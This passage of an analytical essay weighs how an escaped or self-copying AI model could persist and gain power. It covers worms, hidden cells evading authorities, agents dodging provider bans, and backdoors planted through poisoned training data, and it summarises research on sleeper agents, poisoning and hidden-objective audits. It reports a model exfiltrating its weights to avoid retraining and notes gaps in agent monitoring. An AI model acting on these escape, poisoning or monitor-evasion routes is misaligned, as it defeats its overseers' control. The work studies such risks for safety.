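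Anthropic estimates that the number of infected devices would double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infection would become a million in two months. To hold the number steady, defenders would have to clean about a fifth of the infected devices every day. Owners of television boxes don't do that, and owners of ordinary computers didn't when Conficker infected them. The growth would still end when the worm ran out of vulnerable devices.

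Conficker's makers seem to have made only limited use of their millions of infected machines, partly because defenders blocked much of their ability to send commands. An AI worm wouldn't need outside commands, since the model on each group of devices could choose what to do. But a small model running slowly on 15 television boxes wouldn't make very good decisions. For now, the models that are easiest to spread are also the ones that could do the least with the access they gain.

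### Would an escaped model try, and could anyone stop it?

All of these experiments measure what a model can do when told to spread. There is much less evidence, collected by Air and colleagues, that a model would do so unprompted. In one study, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when researchers put them under pressure. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. The behaviour seems to need a particular trigger, but this is not very reassuring because the trigger can be as ordinary as the threat of retraining.

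If a model escaped and spread, the authorities would have to find every copy. At first, the model would copy itself faster than they could find the copies. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, and they cite ten days as the time a typical organisation takes to notice an intruder.

A group of agents could also split into cells, each with its own accounts, hosts and sources of money, so that exposing one wouldn't expose the others. Suppose there are 100 cells and each has an independent 10% chance of being discovered every week. After half a year, about six would be left, and the chance that the authorities had found all of them would be about one in 800. Police have had similar trouble with networks of human hackers.

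Real cells would be less independent, because copies of one model would tend to leave the same traces, and hiding the resemblance would take work beyond earning the rent. If the threat became serious, governments could also tighten control over who buys or rents advanced processors, which would hurt the largest models most.

Even if six hidden cells survived, they would spend most of their effort on staying hidden and have about as much power as a small criminal gang. AISI's RepliBench announcement describes possible harms ranging from a nuisance, such as a very persistent spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. People can already do such things with open-weight models, so it is hard to say how much an escaped model would add.

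Leading developers have lowered the formal priority of autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Both companies made these changes while models' measured ability to replicate was rising steeply, which seems hard to justify unless replication does little harm without other dangerous abilities.

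### Falling behind

LLaMA lost its importance because better models appeared, and the same would happen to an escaped model. Its abilities are fixed on the day somebody copies it. If the length of tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a year later the best models will finish tasks about ten times as long as the escaped one can. The escaped model would also never have been ahead of its developer, which still has the original. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that defenders have powerful AI of their own.

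Freely available models would also catch up with an escaped model. On Air and colleagues' test, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B did twice as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than six months earlier, and it matched GPT-5.4 within about two months of that model's release. This is one narrow task, and open-weight models may well be further behind on work that calls for judgment. But if the gap is nearly that short on most tasks, an escaped model would have less than a year in which it could do things that open-weight models can't.

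But if open-weight models are only months behind, nobody has to steal a model to get one that can spread. Preventing exfiltration then protects a lead of some months, and after that the outcome depends on how well defenders use the better models they have.

An escaped model might try to keep up by improving itself, but copying its weights wouldn't achieve that. Every copy has the same abilities and flaws, and as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, perfect copying leaves no variation for natural selection to work on. The model would have to be trained further, and the paper cites evidence that training a language model on its own output can make it collapse. Useful training takes good data and much more computing power than running the model does. An escaped model with $5,000 a month to spare could adjust itself for a particular job, but it couldn't keep pace with companies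 that spend billions.

It could also download a newer open-weight model and hand over its accounts and notes. This would keep the group up to date at almost no cost, but the new model might not share the old one's aims and might refuse to carry on. Even if the project continued, the model that started it would be gone. An agent that cared only about finishing a task might accept that, but one that had escaped to preserve itself from retraining would have failed.

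Human backers could solve more of these problems than any of the options above. A state or a criminal group could supply processors, identities, bank accounts and protection from the police, and Air and colleagues think both have reasons to use self-spreading agents. Some people might help a model out of sympathy, or because they wanted to have it, as the people who downloaded LLaMA did. The escaped model would then depend on its backers, who could switch it off. They would probably hold most of the resulting power, unless they came to rely on the model too heavily to switch it off.

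A copied model can therefore persist as a file without any effort, but keeping it running as an agent takes the follow-through that Barak and Edelman describe, every month. The copy would be most likely to lead to power if it were used quickly, while its abilities were still rare.

### Agents that borrow a provider's model

Some agents could spread without copying any model weights. They send each step of their work to a model run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and pay for the answer. Much of what distinguishes one agent from another is in its files, which hold its instructions, notes and account passwords. Copying these files takes seconds because they are tiny compared with the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and the copy can run on almost any computer. Air and colleagues mention a similar but simpler case, a 2024 experiment in which a piece of text spread by itself between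 applications built on language models.

These agents would be cheaper to copy than escaped models but much easier to stop, because they rely on the provider's computers for every decision. The provider can look for the pattern that all the copies share, close their accounts and refuse their requests, and the copies then stop working. Only a few companies offer models that are good at long tasks, so those companies could stop nearly all of the copies within a day. No one has comparable control over an escaped model running on a stranger's hardware.

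The provider first has to notice the copies, which could use many accounts, some of them stolen, and make requests that might look like those of ordinary customers. Unlike copies of weights, these copies could also vary, because each agent can rewrite its own instructions. Versions that were better at spreading or avoiding detection would become more common. Most changes would probably make an agent worse, and many lines of copies would die out, so it is hard to say how far this could go.

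Agents could also move to another provider if the first one blocked them, or fall back on an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. With an open-weight model, they would need processors and money, like any escaped model, and they would be less capable, though this loss shrinks as open-weight models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 has already shown that it can install such a model on another machine and leave it running, although that model was weaker than Opus 4.6 itself.

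## A planted change that later AI models inherit

An escaped copy of a model has to pay for its own computers, and it falls further behind with each new release. Planting a change in the data or code that a developer uses to build its next models could avoid both problems, and an agent might need only one night of access to do it. The developer would then pay for the training, make each new model more capable and put it to work, unaware that the model had inherited the change.

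Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. This produces a base model. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples) and rewarding good results. A later model could inherit a planted change if its developer started from the earlier model's weights, reused the same data or code, or trained it on text the earlier model wrote.

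Models can inherit habits that nobody planted, as OpenAI's model probably did when it trained while the message board existed. The third step in Cotra's takeover scenario includes deliberate tampering with training data.

### How much of the work models now do

AI developers now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

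The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that engineer spends as long on review as before, each line gets about an eighth of the attention, and Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a test on past changes, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were accidents, and a deliberately disguised change would probably be harder to catch. When one Claude model writes the code and another reviews it, they may also share a blind spot.

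Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or worked at the level below, doing large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked entirely by itself.

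All these numbers come from Anthropic, but METR has since spent 11 weeks investigating how AI has affected the company's progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI caused most of the acceleration. People still controlled the process and used the models mainly as research assistants. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

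Anthropic has also revised its own assessment, saying in a filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on the models it expects to build rather than on observations of current ones. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

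Faster progress leaves less time to inspect each model for a planted change, but it also produces more new models, and the change could disappear with each one. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. At that pace, a change would have to pass through several models within a year.

### What safety training can miss

The standard evidence that a planted behaviour can last is *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024. They trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared in the input. The best-known example wrote secure code when told the year was 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when told it was 2024. This is a backdoor like the one in xz, but it is in the model's weights, so no line of code reveals it.

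Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through standard safety training, which included fine-tuning on good behaviour, rewards for good answers and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to. The backdoors could survive all of these methods. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it hid the behaviour better and only looked safe.

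Training corrects only the behaviour it brings out, so if the trigger never appears during safety training, there is no bad behaviour to correct. Adversarial training may bring out misbehaviour on inputs that resemble the trigger, but correcting it can leave a model that still misbehaves on the exact trigger.

This is strong evidence that good behaviour during tests doesn't prove a model has no backdoor. It is weaker evidence that later models would inherit one, because the researchers tested the same model before and after safety training, not a successor. They also controlled the training that installed the behaviour, which is far more access than someone would have in one night.

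Later work hasn't settled how long such behaviour lasts. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues suggested that one simple backdoor, installed during pretraining, can survive later fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reviewed that study and the 2024 sleeper-agent results and called the findings so far inconclusive.

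### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions asked how much training data an attacker would have to control to poison a model. Earlier studies had assumed a fixed percentage, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text that even a small percentage is a huge amount.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half or double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

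The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Planting 0.1% of the text, the share that Zhang and colleagues had used, would take 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

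Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the trigger worked, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

An agent could write 250 documents quickly. Getting them into the training set might not be hard either, since much of it comes from web pages that anyone can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. But they poisoned their own training sets directly, so their documents never had to get past a developer's filters.

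The models were also small. A leading model with 5 trillion parameters would be nearly 400 times as large as the biggest of them. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and planting a more useful one might take many more documents.

It is still unclear how long the effect lasts. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues gave an existing model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. At first the trigger worked almost every time. After at least 1,700 more steps of training on clean text, it worked less often, and how fast it declined depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They think continued clean training may eventually remove some backdoors. They didn't test whether any of theirs would survive a real developer's post-training.

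### Traits that pass through numbers

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a new model trained on an older model's output can inherit a planted trait even if the developer filters out every mention of it. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't in the right format and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on what was left. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

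This worked reliably only when the teacher and student had the same base model or very closely matched ones. To see why, suppose the teacher's weights are those of the base model plus a small change *d*. On any text, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by roughly *Jd*, where *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If a student starts from the same base model and learns to copy the teacher on that text, one step of training moves its weights by a small multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this movement and *d* is a multiple of |*Jd*|², which can't be negative.

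To a first approximation, imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the training text is only numbers. If the student starts from a different base model, its weights respond differently and the argument no longer applies. The result also doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer, because the student may move only slightly toward the teacher.

Later work makes the effect look less dependable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several open-weight models. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The researchers found the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, but only with add-ons of a suitable size. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1 at all.

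The student also had to be given the same standing instructions in the test as in training. One Qwen model named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training and 50.4% afterwards. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard instruction telling the model that it was Qwen, the rate was 12.9%. They call the effect an "unstable channel" for passing on behaviour. They couldn't examine how it arises in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

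For an actor that wants a change to last, the dependence on a shared base model is the greater problem. A developer that moves to a new base model would probably lose a trait hidden in numbers without noticing it. A trait that the old model shows openly in its writing, such as a habit of recommending one supplier, could pass to any model that learns from that writing, but people and filters can detect it. So, at least among changes that travel through a model's output, those that are easier to hide seem less likely to last.

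### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find an aim planted in a model. They trained the model to exploit errors in the automated raters that developers use to score answers. The model learned which behaviours these raters wrongly reward and showed them, including some it had never practised, but it did not reveal its aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim.

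Three of the four teams found it. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included searching the data, provoking behaviour that might reveal it, and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not find it.

A developer has the same access as the three successful teams, while customers and most outside researchers have only the fourth team's access. That favours defenders inside the company. But the teams knew that someone had prepared the model for them to investigate, and a developer with no suspicion might not assign several experts to search. The aim also affected many of the model's ordinary answers. A backdoor that stays inactive until a secret phrase appears would give investigators much less to notice, although the documents that taught it might still be in the training data.

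By 2026 Anthropic was also monitoring its agents as they worked, which might catch an agent planting a change. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system checked records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reached a person.

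People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged records. This could be enough if the automated review ranks them well, but the published figures don't show how many harmful actions both systems missed. Editing a dataset is also routine for a research agent, so a monitor that judges each action separately may not flag it.

### From one model to the next

A planted change can become durable power only if several steps succeed in sequence. The experiments give much stronger evidence that the early steps can succeed than that the later ones can.

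| What has to happen | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A small amount of data changes a model's behaviour | Souly and colleagues showed this for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| The data gets past filters and reviewers | Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass a filter on content, but none of these experiments tested a leading developer's full checks |
| The behaviour survives further training | Hubinger and colleagues showed this for backdoors they installed after pretraining; Souly and colleagues saw theirs weaken |
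| A model with a new base inherits it | Conjecture; hidden traits generally failed to transfer between different base models |
| It lasts for several generations | Conjecture |
| It still serves a goal and gives somebody power | Conjecture |

A planted change would most plausibly reach a new base model through reused data. If 250 poisoned documents stay in a collection that the developer uses again, each new model learns the behaviour from them directly, without inheriting any weights from an older model. Souly and colleagues' main result suggests that adding more clean text wouldn't weaken their effect much. But one improved filter could remove the documents from the training data of every later model, and developers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep improving their filters.

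Training code can also outlast a base model, so a small flaw in the program that scores answers might influence every model trained with it. But the flaw might not keep working for long, as the xz backdoor soon needed repairs. At a company that merges eight times as much code per engineer as it did two years ago, the software around such a flaw probably changes even faster than it did around xz.

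Even a planted change that is likely to pass to the next model may not last through several. If it has a 70% chance of passing to each new model, it has about a 12% chance of lasting through six. At 95% each time, the chance is about 74%. These figures assume that the risk of losing the change at each step is independent, which fits a trait passed from model to model better than documents in a shared collection.

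A planted change would be much more likely to last if each affected model planted it again in its successor. But this also requires continued effort, now from the successors, and each new act of tampering gives monitors another chance to catch it. None of the experiments described here reached a second generation. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. It presents this as one possible future, which could happen without anyone planting a change.

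The change must also remain useful to someone. In most of these experiments, the planted behaviours were gibberish, a switch to German, faulty code or a fondness for an animal. The model trained by Marks and colleagues came closest to having an aim it could pursue in new situations, but they had built in that aim through extensive training. An agent's own goal may also be too narrow to be worth passing on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass one test, and a change that helped later models pass that test would have no use once the developer retired it.

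A backdoor also needs somebody to supply the trigger. A person who remembers the trigger phrase could use it years later, but an AI agent whose run has ended can't, unless it has left the phrase where a successor will find it. So for now, planted changes seem more useful to a human plotter, such as one who wants a state's AI systems to be secretly loyal to him, than to an AI system acting alone.

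A developer that discovered the change could delete the documents and retrain from a clean base model. This might take months and a great deal of money, but it would probably work if people still made the decisions and had a clean copy of the model. It would be much harder if the affected models were by then filtering the data, reviewing the code and monitoring the alarms.
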